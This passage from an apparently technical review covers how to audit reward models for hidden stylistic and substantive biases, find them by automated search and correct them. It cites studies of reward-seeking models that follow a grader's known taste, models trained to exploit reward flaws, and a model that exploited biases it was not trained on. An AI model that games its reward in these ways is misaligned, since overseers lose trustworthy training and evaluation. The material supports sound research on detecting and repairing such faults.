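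Other audits examine who benefits from such scorers. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) ask whose taste LAION-Aesthetics represents. According to Xu's summary, English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts supplied many of its ratings. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that optimising images with either of two common reward models made people of various ethnicities look increasingly White. Xu's result does not contradict this, because it concerns skin brightness, which is much narrower than apparent ethnicity.

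Direct evidence also shows that reward models for images can override a request. Mannering and colleagues asked an image generator for "a photo of an unattractive face", then adjusted its output over 20 steps to raise the score from the reward model HPSv2.1. The average attractiveness of the faces, as estimated by another model on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87, even though HPSv2.1 had the prompt and was supposed to reward images that matched it.

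### What a positive result means

A positive bias strength means that an edit raised one reward model's scores on one set of prompts. The developer has to choose a standard for judging whether that is a fault. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the majority choice of human raters, and *One Bias After Another* used correctness. Mannering and colleagues proposed that attractiveness should affect the score only when the prompt asks for it.

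Whether a reward model passes depends on the standard. One that chooses lists 89.5% of the time matches the human raters, but would fail a rule that layout must never affect the score. The size of the effect also matters, and skew does not measure it. A reward model could prefer longer answers in 60% of pairs by an average margin of 0.01 or of 2, and these would affect optimisation very differently.

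Human raters are the natural standard for most stylistic questions, but they can't expose a taste that they share with the reward model. Mannering and colleagues, for example, had 47 people rank sets of four faces, all described as AI-generated. Two faces in each set were real photographs, and people tended to rank the one they found more attractive above the other, even when the instructions asked only about image quality. A reward model that favours attractive faces would seem accurate if it were judged against these rankings. The researchers could identify the bias only because they had an independent reason to think that the two photographs were equally good.

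## How can preferences that nobody suspected be found?

A counterfactual test can measure a preference only after someone has thought to test for it. Benchmarks have the same limitation, because they vary only the features their designers had in mind. For example, the reward model Skywork-V2-8B handles differences in length and formatting well. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), it picked the better answer in 86.5% of RM-Bench's hard pairs, while an earlier Skywork model of the same size did so in only 49.3%, about the same as guessing. But on some topics it also prefers triple spaces between words, which few developers would think to check. Wang and colleagues (ICML 2026) found this preference with an automated search.

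### A search guided by rewards

The search looks for attributes that have a positive bias strength but that a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers less than half the time. Wang and colleagues ran the search separately on 20 topics, from Python debugging to dream interpretation, because a preference may exist for only one kind of request. On each topic, it has five steps:

1. Six open language models answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model reads several answers to one prompt, with their scores, and proposes features that go with a high reward. The search merges similar proposals and starts with 64 attributes.
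2. GPT-5 mini adds each attribute to a set of answers and changes as little else as possible. The reward model scores both versions, and the judge compares them.
3. The search keeps about 16 attributes with the best trade-off between a high reward and a low win rate with the judge. It gives priority to those that no other candidate beats on both measures.
4. A language model writes four variations of each surviving attribute, and the search tests and selects again. It repeats this until it has tried 320 attributes.
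5. Up to ten attributes go on to validation, which uses new prompts and rewriters from three companies. An attribute passes if both effects are still statistically significant after a correction for the number of attributes in this step.

The instructions in the first step leave out the purpose of the search. If they included it, the language model might simply list reward model biases that researchers have already published. Wang and colleagues also reverse the scores, so the language model has to explain why some answers did badly. This steers it towards features that sound like faults.

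Searching in rounds seemed to help. With the same total of 320 attributes, five rounds gave better results than three, and three better than a single batch. However, Wang and colleagues ran each version only once.

### What the search found

Wang and colleagues removed duplicates and attributes that did not seem undesirable to them, which left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. A final test on unseen prompts confirmed 10 of them. The table gives some examples, with the lowest and highest estimates from the three rewriters:

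| Attribute | Topic | Change in reward | Judge preferred it | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Political opinions | 1.00 to 1.27 | 2% | Yes |
| Short explanations in brackets | AI consciousness | 1.47 to 2.16 | 26–39% | Yes |
| Unsourced quotation from a named official | Made-up events | 1.10 to 1.29 | 8–18% | Yes |
| Suggestion to see a mental health professional | Conspiracy theories | 2.46 to 3.20 | 17–26% | Yes |
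| "Hope this helps!" at the end | Python debugging | 0.88 to 0.96 | 50% | No |
| Long bullet points instead of short ones | TikTok ideas | 0.27 to 6.37 | 18–33% | No |

Most of the confirmed attributes concern substance more than style. Triple spaces and bracketed explanations are the clearest exceptions.

The search reached triple spaces by an indirect route, which began when one of the sampled answers happened to contain a typo:

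| Round | Attribute | Change in reward | Judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor spelling errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 2 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 3 | Extra spacing between words | 0.91 | 22% |
| 4 | Triple spaces between words | 0.41 | 3% |

The first two attributes lowered the reward. The search presumably kept them because the judge rated them so poorly that they were still near the best trade-off. A search that kept only attributes that raised the reward would have dropped this line of attributes in the first round.

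Wang and colleagues then tested triple spaces on all 20 topics. The bias strength ranged from 2.37, for requests to affirm a conspiracy theory, to −3.68, for requests to draft a workplace email. It was clearly positive on 11 topics and clearly negative on seven. The average across all 20 was only 0.07, so an audit that pooled the topics would have found almost nothing.

On questions about events that never happened, the search found that the reward model favoured quotations attributed to an official. In one example, the rewriter had an invented newspaper editor say "That's false." Wang and colleagues suspected a wider preference for invented detail, so they wrote their own attribute, which asked for specific and subtly false information about the event. It raised the reward by 2.52, about twice as much as the quotations did, but the judge preferred it only 15.6% of the time. The search's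 description may cover only part of a preference, so someone has to read the pairs behind each finding.

### Tastes that the judge shares

Seven of the 17 candidates failed the final test. Four had no clear effect on the reward, and the other three raised it but the judge did not clearly object to them. One of those three, "Hope this helps!", added about 0.9 to the reward, which by the Bradley-Terry formula means raters should choose the version with the phrase about 71% of the time. The judge had no preference, so Wang and colleagues do not count this as a bias. A developer who didn't want the same cheerful closing on every answer would still want to know about it.

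If the judge had favoured the phrase, the search would probably have discarded it in the third step. The search can therefore miss preferences that the judge shares with the reward model, which is a serious weakness because AI judges and reward models often learn from similar data. If both favour numbered lists, for example, the search treats lists as a good quality.

Without the judge, the most highly rewarded attributes would include accuracy and relevance, which deserve their reward, and someone would have to pick out the unwanted ones by hand. Restricting the search to edits that leave the content unchanged would shorten the list to sort through. Wang and colleagues also point out that their method can compare any two models. A developer could therefore replace the judge with the previous version of the reward model and look for new preferences, although this would miss any that both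 versions share.

### Human labels instead of a judge

*RewardExplainer* compares the reward model with people. It trains a language model, the explainer, to read two scored answers and describe why the reward model prefers one of them. The explainer first learns to imitate GPT-4o's explanations. It then proposes several explanations for each of 4,000 pairs, and another model tests them by editing the answers. An explanation passes if adding the feature it describes to the lower-scoring answer raises that answer's reward, and removing the feature from the higher-scoring answer lowers its reward. Further training with DPO makes the explainer more likely to produce explanations that pass.

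With FsfairX as the reward model, this further training raised the share of explanations that passed both tests from 32.3% to 48.4%. For GPT-4o's explanations, the share was 35.6%. A change of any size in the right direction passes a test, so edits that moved the reward up or down at random would pass both tests 25% of the time.

To look for biases, the researchers applied the explainer to 50 pairs scored by another open reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. They kept an explanation only if it passed both tests and the reward model had disagreed with the human choice. GPT-5.5 grouped the results into six biases:

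- padding
- polished, expert-sounding language
- repeating the context that the user gave
- mentioning uses beyond the request
- assertive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

The example of polished language changes "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%."

Some of these biases were already suspected. The instructions for GPT-4o's explanations listed length, redundancy, prestige language and confidence as possible shortcuts, and about a fifth of the training pairs came from datasets built around known faults of reward models. The preference for precise uncertainty is more surprising because it seems to conflict with the preference for assertive wording, though both could make an answer sound more expert.

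Like any comparison with a human baseline, this one misses tastes that the raters share with the reward model. The small sample also makes rare attributes hard to find. Fifty pairs contain 100 answers, so an attribute that occurs in 1% of answers has a 37% chance of not appearing at all.

*RewardExplainer* also summarises a reward model's preferences without needing cases where the model and people disagree. From 100 pairs, it listed 15 preferences for RM-Mistral-7B, including headings and lists, friendly framing, closing summaries and explicit confidence percentages. Such a list can include tastes the model shares with people, but a developer still has to decide which preferences are unwanted.

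*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searches the labels for preferences before any reward model has learned from them. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes patterns as short programs, such as one that checks whether an answer has more than a certain number of list items. The method runs each program on the whole dataset and tests whether the result predicts the label, then repeats the test on held-out data.

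Ravuru and Srivastava developed the method for text classifiers but also tried it on the six sections of RewardBench 2. In the section on staying focused on the request, length and formatting were the main signs of a rejected answer. In the safety section, apologetic refusals predicted the label every time they occurred. In the section on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns was significant.

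They did not test a reward model on these patterns, and in their experiments, classifiers did not always rely on the patterns that predicted the labels. The method found ten such patterns in a large collection of sentence pairs. After training on this data, the language model BERT relied on nine of them, but RoBERTa, a stronger model, relied on only six. On film reviews, words that expressed a positive or negative opinion predicted the labels well. But editing out such a word without changing the opinion hardly affected BERT's predictions, and none of the 13 patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava could test was a shortcut. A reward model may likewise ignore a pattern in preference data, or the pattern may reflect real quality.

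Short programs can reliably detect a rare word or an extra space without a judge or a rewriter, but they cannot detect warmth or a pompous tone. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their method misses such shortcuts.

### Searches that need no proposals

All these methods depend on a language model to identify the attribute first. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, avoided this by testing every possible one-token answer. They had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies (about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens) as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

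Two reward models from the same developer gave very different results. One scored "LOVE" highest, and the other "freedom". The first model's ten highest-scoring tokens also included "sonder", an obscure word that a writer coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. "Sonder" even scored well as an answer to a question about the worst thing ever. Probably nobody would have thought to include it in a list of words to test.

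The complete rankings also showed that most of the reward models gave higher scores to more common words. This could be partly because common words tend to be more positive. When Christian and colleagues controlled for positivity, the effect remained significant in two of the ten models when the question asked for the best thing, five when it asked for the greatest and eight when it asked for the worst. They suggest that this preference may come from the underlying language models. Some reward models also gave very low scores to the names of minority groups, perhaps because these names appeared mostly in rejected answers in the training data.

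The method reveals little about longer answers. A word that scores well as a complete answer may make no difference in the middle of a paragraph, and a single token has no layout or tone. Christian and colleagues also used an optimisation algorithm to find high-scoring answers of several tokens, but this search was incomplete because there are far too many such sequences to test them all. Many of the answers it found were ungrammatical, and emoji were common.

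Another option is to look inside the reward model. The sparse autoencoders that Movva and colleagues used on human preference data can also break down a reward model's internal activity into features. The final layer usually computes the reward as a weighted sum of its inputs. If an autoencoder expresses these inputs as a sum of features, then

contribution of feature i to the reward = fᵢ × (w · dᵢ)

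Here fᵢ is how active the feature is, dᵢ is the list of numbers that represents it, and w is the list of weights in the final layer. An auditor can rank the features by their contributions, then read the answers in which the highest-ranking ones are active. For features from earlier layers, the auditor has to estimate the effect on the reward by experiment, because the later layers transform those features.

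This could reveal tastes that the reward model shares with people and AI judges, because the ranking does not depend on either. Wang and colleagues tried to find undesirable features that raised the reward, but report that their first experiments were "not as fruitful" as the search. They still consider the approach viable and don't explain what went wrong. One possible difficulty is that an autoencoder may have no separate feature for a rare attribute, or that a feature may be too hard to describe for the auditor to build counterfactual pairs. The approach also requires access to the reward model's internals, while the search needs only its scores. Sparse features may be more useful for repair, as in *SteerRM* (2026).

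The methods therefore differ in which kinds of taste they can find:

| Method | Taste shared by people and AI judges | One rare word | Tone, such as warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search by Wang and colleagues | No | Only if a language model proposes it | Yes |
| *RewardExplainer*, biases only | No | Unlikely with 50 pairs | Yes |
| Label search by Ravuru and Srivastava | Yes, if it shows in the labels | Only if a language model proposes it | No |
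| One-token answers | Yes | Yes, but only as a complete answer | No |
| Sparse features | Yes | Only if it has its own feature | Possibly |

### False alarms

A search that tests many attributes will find some effects by chance. If 320 attributes had no effect, about 16 would pass a test at the usual 5% level.

Suppose a search ends with ten attributes, and each is tested for an effect. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no effect. Four attributes have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.018, and the other six have p-values above 0.1. Without a correction, the first four pass the 0.05 threshold. But if none of the ten had a real effect, the chance of at least one passing would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. The four lowest become 0.01, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.18,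 so only one attribute still passes.

Ravuru and Srivastava use a less strict correction, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.005, the next with 0.010, the next with 0.015 and so on. It accepts every attribute up to the last one that is below its limit, so all four pass in this example. The procedure limits the expected share of false findings among those it accepts to 5%, while Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false finding to 5%. The less strict correction is probably better for a list of suspected preferences that developers will test again.

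Wang and colleagues required an effect to appear with at least two of the three rewriters, because statistical correction does not protect against a rewriter's habits. For each attribute, they doubled the second-smallest of the three p-values, multiplied it by 17 for the number of candidates, and required the result to be below 0.01. This meant the second-smallest p-value had to be below about 0.0003.

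Candidates had to be tested with more than one rewriter because the estimated effect of an attribute can depend on which model edits the text. Long bullet points raised the reward by 6.37 when GPT-5 mini did the rewriting, but by only 0.27 and 0.99 with the other two rewriters. GPT-5 mini gave the highest of the three estimates for 12 of the 17 candidates. It was also the only rewriter used during the search, so the search may have selected attributes that scored well partly because of how GPT-5 mini edits text.

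### Misses

Strict correction also causes the search to miss real preferences. The table shows how this affects an attribute with a bias strength of 0.2, if the differences in reward have a standard deviation of 1 and the test looks only for an increase:

| Attributes tested | Required p-value (Bonferroni) | Chance of detection with 200 pairs | Pairs needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 88% | 155 |
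| 10 | 0.005 | 60% | 290 |
| 320 | 0.00016 | 22% | 490 |
| 6,400 | 0.000008 | 7% | 670 |

The last row corresponds to 320 attributes on each of 20 topics. Validating the finalists on new prompts avoids most of this loss. Because those prompts weren't used to choose the finalists, the correction has to cover only ten attributes per topic. Using more pairs also helps, since testing 6,400 attributes instead of one requires only about four times as many pairs per attribute. A reward model needs little compute to score them, but in the search by Wang and colleagues the judge also had to evaluate each pair, which was the main expense.

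More pairs do not help detect a preference for an attribute that nobody proposes. To measure this problem, Wang and colleagues planted known preferences. They used the same model as both the reward model and the judge. If an answer had a certain attribute, they added a bonus to the reward model's score and a penalty to the judge's score. The three attributes were an opening such as "Sure", section headings and lists. They also added random noise to both scores.

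The language model often proposed the planted attribute even when the bonus was small compared with the noise. The success rate depended more on how common the attribute was in the sampled answers. It was highest when many answers had the attribute and many did not, and fell when the attribute was very rare or nearly universal. The test had only ten trials per setting and covered only the first step of the search. It was also fairly easy, because the planted attributes are among the first features anyone would notice. The good results with a weak bonus suggest that the language model was partly proposing whatever stood out in the text, whether or not it was associated with a high reward.

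Variation can help the search find features that are missing from its samples. Five of the 17 candidates, including triple spaces, appeared in none of the sampled answers that Wang and colleagues checked. But the search found triple spaces only because of a typo, and it reported them on only one topic, although the later test found a clear preference for them on 11. There may therefore also be hidden preferences on the 13 topics where the search reported no candidates.

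## Does an audit before training predict what the trained model will do?

An audit lists the attributes that a reward model favours, but these can differ from the attributes that become more common in the trained model. It raises a false alarm when it flags an attribute that the policy never produces. It misses attributes that the reward model doesn't favour in themselves but that become more common during training because they tend to appear in better answers.

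### What training does to an attribute's rate

Both errors follow from an equation that Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, apply to reinforcement learning. Let s be 1 if an answer has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If the averages are over the old policy's answers, then

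new rate = average of (ω × s)

change in rate = average of (ω × s) − average of s = covariance of ω and s

The last step works because ω always averages 1. If 10% of answers have an attribute, and a training step makes those answers 1.2 times as likely on average, the rate rises to 12%. George Price published the equation in 1970 to describe natural selection.

Bias strength does not appear in the equation. An attribute spreads if the answers that have it become more likely, whatever the reason. If no answer has the attribute, s is always 0 and so is the covariance. Soubki and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. An attribute that no answer had could not become more or less common, however strongly it was meant to be associated with reward.

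The preference for triple spaces is probably a false alarm of this kind for most policies. An audit can also flag an attribute that becomes rarer during training. If a reward model adds 0.2 for exclamation marks, but answers that contain them score 0.3 lower for other reasons, those answers will usually still score lower than answers without them.

### Attributes that accompany quality

Training can also amplify an attribute that the reward model penalises, which is harder to notice. Suppose a reward model deducts 0.1 for an attribute, but answers with it are 0.3 better in other ways, giving them a net lead of 0.2. If quality is otherwise equally spread among answers with and without the attribute, training amplifies it just as if the reward model had added 0.2 for it.

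*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) tested four reward models that score well on a standard benchmark. In direct comparisons of similar answers, all four scored the version without the word "AI" higher. The researchers then used them for best-of-n sampling on a model whose answers tended to be better when they contained the word. The share of winning answers that contained "AI" still rose with n for all four reward models. The researchers created this link between the word and quality for the experiment, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces such links.

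Soubki and colleagues found a similar effect with a reward based only on whether answers were correct. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on four-option multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint, such as "Another person suggested D". In separate runs, the hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time.

After 100 updates, the researchers tested the models on questions with wrong hints. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. The wrong hints had almost no effect on the other models or on a control trained without hints. A counterfactual audit of this reward would find no preference for hints, because agreeing with a hint earns no extra reward once correctness is held constant.

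This kind of growth depends on the plain correlation between attribute and reward in the policy's own answers. That correlation can be good evidence of what training will spread, even though it is poor evidence of what a reward model favours. In another experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model while it learned school mathematics. Features correlated with high reward at the start generally became more active, those correlated with low reward became less active, and the neutral ones mostly stayed near their starting levels. The changes levelled off after three to five updates, although the model's accuracy kept improving. The starting correlation therefore indicated the direction of change but not its size.

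The equation can't be used to forecast, because ω is known only after the training step. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

### Do better test scores mean better policies?

Most research on whether tests predict the results of training has looked at accuracy, the share of pairs in which a reward model picks the better answer. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that a reward model scores only what the current policy writes during training, so its accuracy on a benchmark's prompts and answers may be misleading.

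*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its scores strongly predict how well a reward model does in best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning, performance also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same family of language models. A reward model that does well in best-of-n sampling therefore won't necessarily do well in training.

*R-Align* (2026) studies AI judges that explain their verdicts, and compares their test scores with the performance of policies trained on them. Accuracy only weakly predicted policy performance, and a score that also took into account whether the judge's reasons were sound predicted it much better. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models. Scores on M-RewardBench, an existing multilingual benchmark, hardly predicted the policies' performance, while scores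 on the paper's own benchmark, CARE, predicted it well.

| Test of the reward model or judge | Correlation with the policy's performance |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on three benchmarks (*R-Align*) | 0.37, 0.38 and 0.22 |
| Score that includes the reasons, on HelpSteer3 (*R-Align*) | 0.95 |
| Accuracy on M-RewardBench | Below 0.32, not significant |
| Accuracy on CARE | Above 0.77 |

The low figures for accuracy in *R-Align* may partly reflect a narrow range of scores. All the judges scored between 73% and 76% on HelpSteer3, which makes them hard to rank. The high figures also call for some caution, because each is for a measure that the same paper proposed. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) likewise reports a higher correlation for its own benchmark than for others. A new benchmark may predict better because it resembles the tasks its designers used to test the policies.

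These studies also measured the policies' overall quality. None tested whether a reward model with a stronger preference for bold type produces a policy that uses more of it.

Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, come closer to predicting particular traits. They tried to predict, from the preference data alone, how DPO would change the values expressed by a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. For each pair of answers, they measured the difference in the model's internal activity and compared it with directions that represent values. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.741. The same approach might work for warmth or formality. In September 2026, Ai2, the institute behind OLMo, reported that the company Goodfire had used Ai2's open training data to predict how preference training would change a model's behaviour and to trace unwanted behaviour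 to individual examples.

### Reward Auditor

Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, link training results to an audit that includes changes of style. They begin with pairs in which one answer is known to be better, and use the Bradley-Terry formula to calculate the reward model's confidence in that answer. They then apply ten kinds of change:

| Changes to the prompt | Changes to the answers |
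|---|---|
| Quotation marks or other emphasis | Synonyms |
| Extra spaces around punctuation | More length and detail |
| A random username | Headings, lists and other layout |
| A random web link | Translation |
| Typing errors | Translation with more length and layout |

For each pair, let d be the confidence before the change minus the confidence after it. The size of the effect is

effect size = average of d / standard deviation of d

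To find out whether the loss could be due to chance, the audit uses a permutation test. If a change had no systematic effect, each pair would be as likely to gain confidence as to lose the same amount. The test therefore flips the sign of each d at random, recalculates the result and repeats this many times. If c of B random versions give a result at least as large as the real one, then

p = (c + 1) / (B + 1)

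When four of 999 random versions match or exceed the real result, p is 0.005. A reward model fails only if the loss is statistically significant and larger than a margin chosen in advance. Because each reward model has ten tests, Zang and colleagues use a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It sets a looser threshold for a group of changes, such as changes to the answers, if real effects seem more common in that group.

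Of 26 reward models tested on ordinary conversations from RM-Bench, about four in five failed at least one test. Changes to the answers generally did more damage than changes to the prompts, and synonyms and translation did the most. The Llama-based Skywork V2 model had an effect size of 0.45 for synonyms and −0.49 for added layout. The negative figure means the model became more confident in the better answer, which the audit doesn't count as a weakness because it tests only for losses of confidence.

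The audit may overlook simple stylistic preferences. Its formal definition implies that both answers in a pair receive the same change. If so, a fixed bonus for headings raises both rewards equally and cancels out when they are compared. The audit would then measure whether a new style makes the reward model worse at recognising quality, rather than whether the model favours that style.

To see whether these weaknesses affect training, Zang and colleagues chose five reward models with low risk and five with high risk. They used each to train two policies from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One policy learned from clean data, while the other learned from prompts with added noise and wrote some of its answers in the altered styles. GPT-4o then compared the two policies' answers and was told to ignore style.

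The second policy won less often when the reward model's risk was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.881. This is good evidence that the measured weaknesses can harm training under similar conditions. But with only ten reward models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.55 to −0.97, and choosing models from the two extremes tends to strengthen a correlation. The audit and the training also used conversations from the same benchmark. Because GPT-4o had to ignore style, the experiment doesn't show whether any stylistic habit spread.

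### Policies that follow a grader's known taste

In the cases discussed so far, an attribute could spread only if the policy already produced it. But a policy that had learned what its grader rewards could in principle adopt a style without ever having been rewarded for it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, tested how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards.

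One of the styles they used was a choice between two ways of building a list in Python. A list comprehension does it in one line, and a for-loop takes several. The researchers trained one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks which stated that graders reward comprehensions, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers loops. A second copy read the reverse. They then calculated

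grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader likes them − rate of comprehensions when the grader likes loops

If the copies used comprehensions 70% and 20% of the time, the gap would be 50 percentage points. The opposing authority is meant to rule out simpler explanations. Without it, a model might write more comprehensions because the articles kept mentioning them, or because it inferred that users want them too.

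Højmark and colleagues applied this to several checkpoints (saved versions) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 before any safety training. Across three neutral coding styles, the grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gaps stayed small and changed comparatively little.

One check used models that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in their rewards. For one based on gpt-oss-120b, the average gap for comprehensions was 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model. The gap grew far less for a weaker exploiter based on Kimi K2.5. These results support the measure, but the models were deliberately trained to behave this way, so the results don't show how often such behaviour arises in ordinary training.

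*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on OLMo 3, which has public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This was one person's course project, but its code, training documents and outputs are public, whereas outsiders can't examine the o3 checkpoints. Both results may be correct, since the models and their training differ. For now, the evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning increases the grader gap comes from one run at one company.

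The connection to hidden preferences is also indirect. The models learned what graders like from documents, and nobody writes documents about a preference that hasn't been found. Descriptions of published biases, however, can end up in training data. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), working at Anthropic, found in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that a model trained on descriptions of 52 reward model biases, and then trained with DPO to exploit most of them, also exploited some that the DPO data had left out.

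### A cheap forecast

Developers can get a rough forecast without training anything. They sample many answers from the starting policy, measure how often an attribute appears, and score the answers with the reward model. They then calculate how often the attribute appears in the answers that best-of-n sampling selects, and plot that rate against n.

One set of samples is enough for every n. If a prompt has N answers ranked from 1 (worst) to N (best), the answer with rank k wins a random draw of n different answers with probability

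C(k − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose a prompt has four answers and only the second best, with rank 3, mentions a goblin:

| n | Chance that the winner mentions a goblin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 0% |

The rate rises and then falls as n increases, because the goblin answer scores higher than weak answers but lower than the best one. A developer who checked only n = 2 would expect the rate to keep rising.

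The forecast avoids both errors described at the start of this section. An attribute that never appears stays at zero, and one that accompanies quality rises even if the reward model slightly dislikes it. Combined with the bias strength from counterfactual pairs, the curve also suggests why an attribute is spreading:

| | Rate rises with n | Rate stays flat or falls |
|---|---|---|
| Positive bias strength | The preference is likely to spread | The attribute is absent or comes with worse answers |
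| Zero or negative bias strength | The attribute comes with better answers | No sign of a problem |

Developers can look for preferences for words and punctuation without listing candidates in advance. A program can count every word in the winning answers and compare the counts with those in all the answers. Because this tests thousands of words, it requires a correction for chance findings.

A small rise in an audit can precede a large one in training. In the earlier example, the preference that raised an attribute from 1% to only 1.6% with n = 64 raised it to 36% in training. Reliably telling 1.6% from 1% takes roughly 2,500 prompts, or 160,000 answers, which is still far less work than a full training run.

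Increasing n doesn't bring the forecast much closer to training. Even n = 1,024 gives a KL distance of 5.9, compared with about 200 for the trained policy in that example. The curve is therefore more useful for identifying which attributes will start to grow than for predicting their final levels.

### What the forecast leaves out

Best-of-n sampling always draws from the starting policy, while reinforcement learning draws from a policy that keeps changing. Suppose goblins appear in one in 100 playful answers and one in 10,000 plain ones, and 5% of answers are playful. A sample of 1,000 answers has a 55% chance of containing no goblins. If training makes 80% of answers playful, a sample of the same size will contain about eight answers with goblins, and their rewards can now influence training. Repeating the forecast at several checkpoints would catch some of these changes. Soubki and colleagues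 recommend tracking unwanted traits throughout training instead of only at the end.

The forecast also treats each prompt separately, so it can't predict transfer from one setting to another, such as the spread of goblins beyond the Nerdy personality. The arithmetic experiment is an even clearer example. An answer that follows a wrong hint earns no reward, so best-of-n sampling would select against such answers and the forecast would show them becoming less common. But training on other prompts, where hints were often right, led the models to follow nearly every wrong hint.

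Finally, developers may train a model on its predecessor's answers, and filtering out the visible attribute may not stop the new model from inheriting it. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted behaviours that a version of Google's Gemini had picked up from supervised fine-tuning, including confusion about the date. For some small sets of prompts, removing them from the data did not remove this confusion, but having a different model write the answers did. Their examples were not stylistic, but if style passes on in the same way, the next model could inherit a habit of writing "goblin" from filtered data that never contains the word. Developers would then have to measure the habit's rate again after fine-tuning.

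## What can be done about a preference once it is found?

Developers can correct an unwanted preference in the preference data, in the finished reward model, or in the reward just before training uses it. All three corrections can go too far. For example, a developer who removes a preference for long answers may end up with a reward model that penalises them even when the reader needs the detail.

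### Changing the data

Developers can repair the data by changing labels, as Movva and colleagues did when they reversed votes for harmful answers, or by deleting examples, as OpenAI did with examples containing creature words. Both methods depend on how often the attribute appears. If only 1% of 10,000 pairs differ in it, there are 100 labels to reverse. Developers can avoid this limit by writing new counterfactual pairs.

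Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model to reduce its preference for lists, length, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. For each attribute, they found training pairs in which neither answer had it, had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, and paired the altered loser with the original winner. They mixed in ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena so that the reward model would not learn only from edited text.

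Average miscalibration, the share of controlled pairs in which the reward model disagreed with most raters, fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between the model and people in how often they chose the version with more of the attribute fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on the general benchmark RewardBench hardly changed. Miscalibration fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose by 4.7 points for lists and 3.8 for sycophancy.

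The two increases are over-corrections. Before the repair, the reward models favoured lists about as much as people did, and favoured sycophancy less. But the answer with the attribute always lost in the new pairs, so training lowered the preference regardless of its starting level. Developers could instead add pairs with the same content in both answers, and label them so that each version wins as often as people prefer it. People preferred the longer version in 33.7% of the controlled pairs, so it would win about a third of the added ones. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this would train the reward model to score the longer version about 0.68 lower than the shorter one. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test this variant.

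### Editing the reward model

Other methods leave the reward model's training alone and change its internal activity while it scores an answer. *One Bias After Another* removes a single direction from that activity. To find the direction for length, the researchers recorded the final layer's activity for concise and verbose versions of correct answers to mathematics problems. They subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length 1, which gives a direction p. For a new answer with activity h,

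corrected activity = h − α × (p · h) × p

The constant α sets the strength of the correction. If the reward is a weighted sum of this activity, with weights w, then

corrected reward = r − α × (p · h) × (w · p)

Here p · h measures how strongly the reward model represents the answer as verbose, and w · p measures how much it rewards verbosity. The correction lowers the reward for verbose answers if w · p is positive and raises it if w · p is negative, so the same procedure can correct opposite faults. In the older DeBERTa model, which favoured long answers, it lowered the correlation between length and reward from 0.611 to 0.067. In the Llama-based Skywork model, which penalised padding, it raised the correlation slightly, from 0.267 to 0.305.

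The side effects were small. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the five reward models each picked the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

The right correction strength depends on the reward model. An ideal reward model would favour a statement of high confidence when an answer is correct and low confidence when it is wrong. For one Skywork model, correction with α = 1 raised the correlation between favoured confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39, but α = 1.5 lowered it to 0.01. For another, α = 1 lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13. The method did not work for sycophancy, because it could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without reducing agreement with their correct ones or causing other problems.

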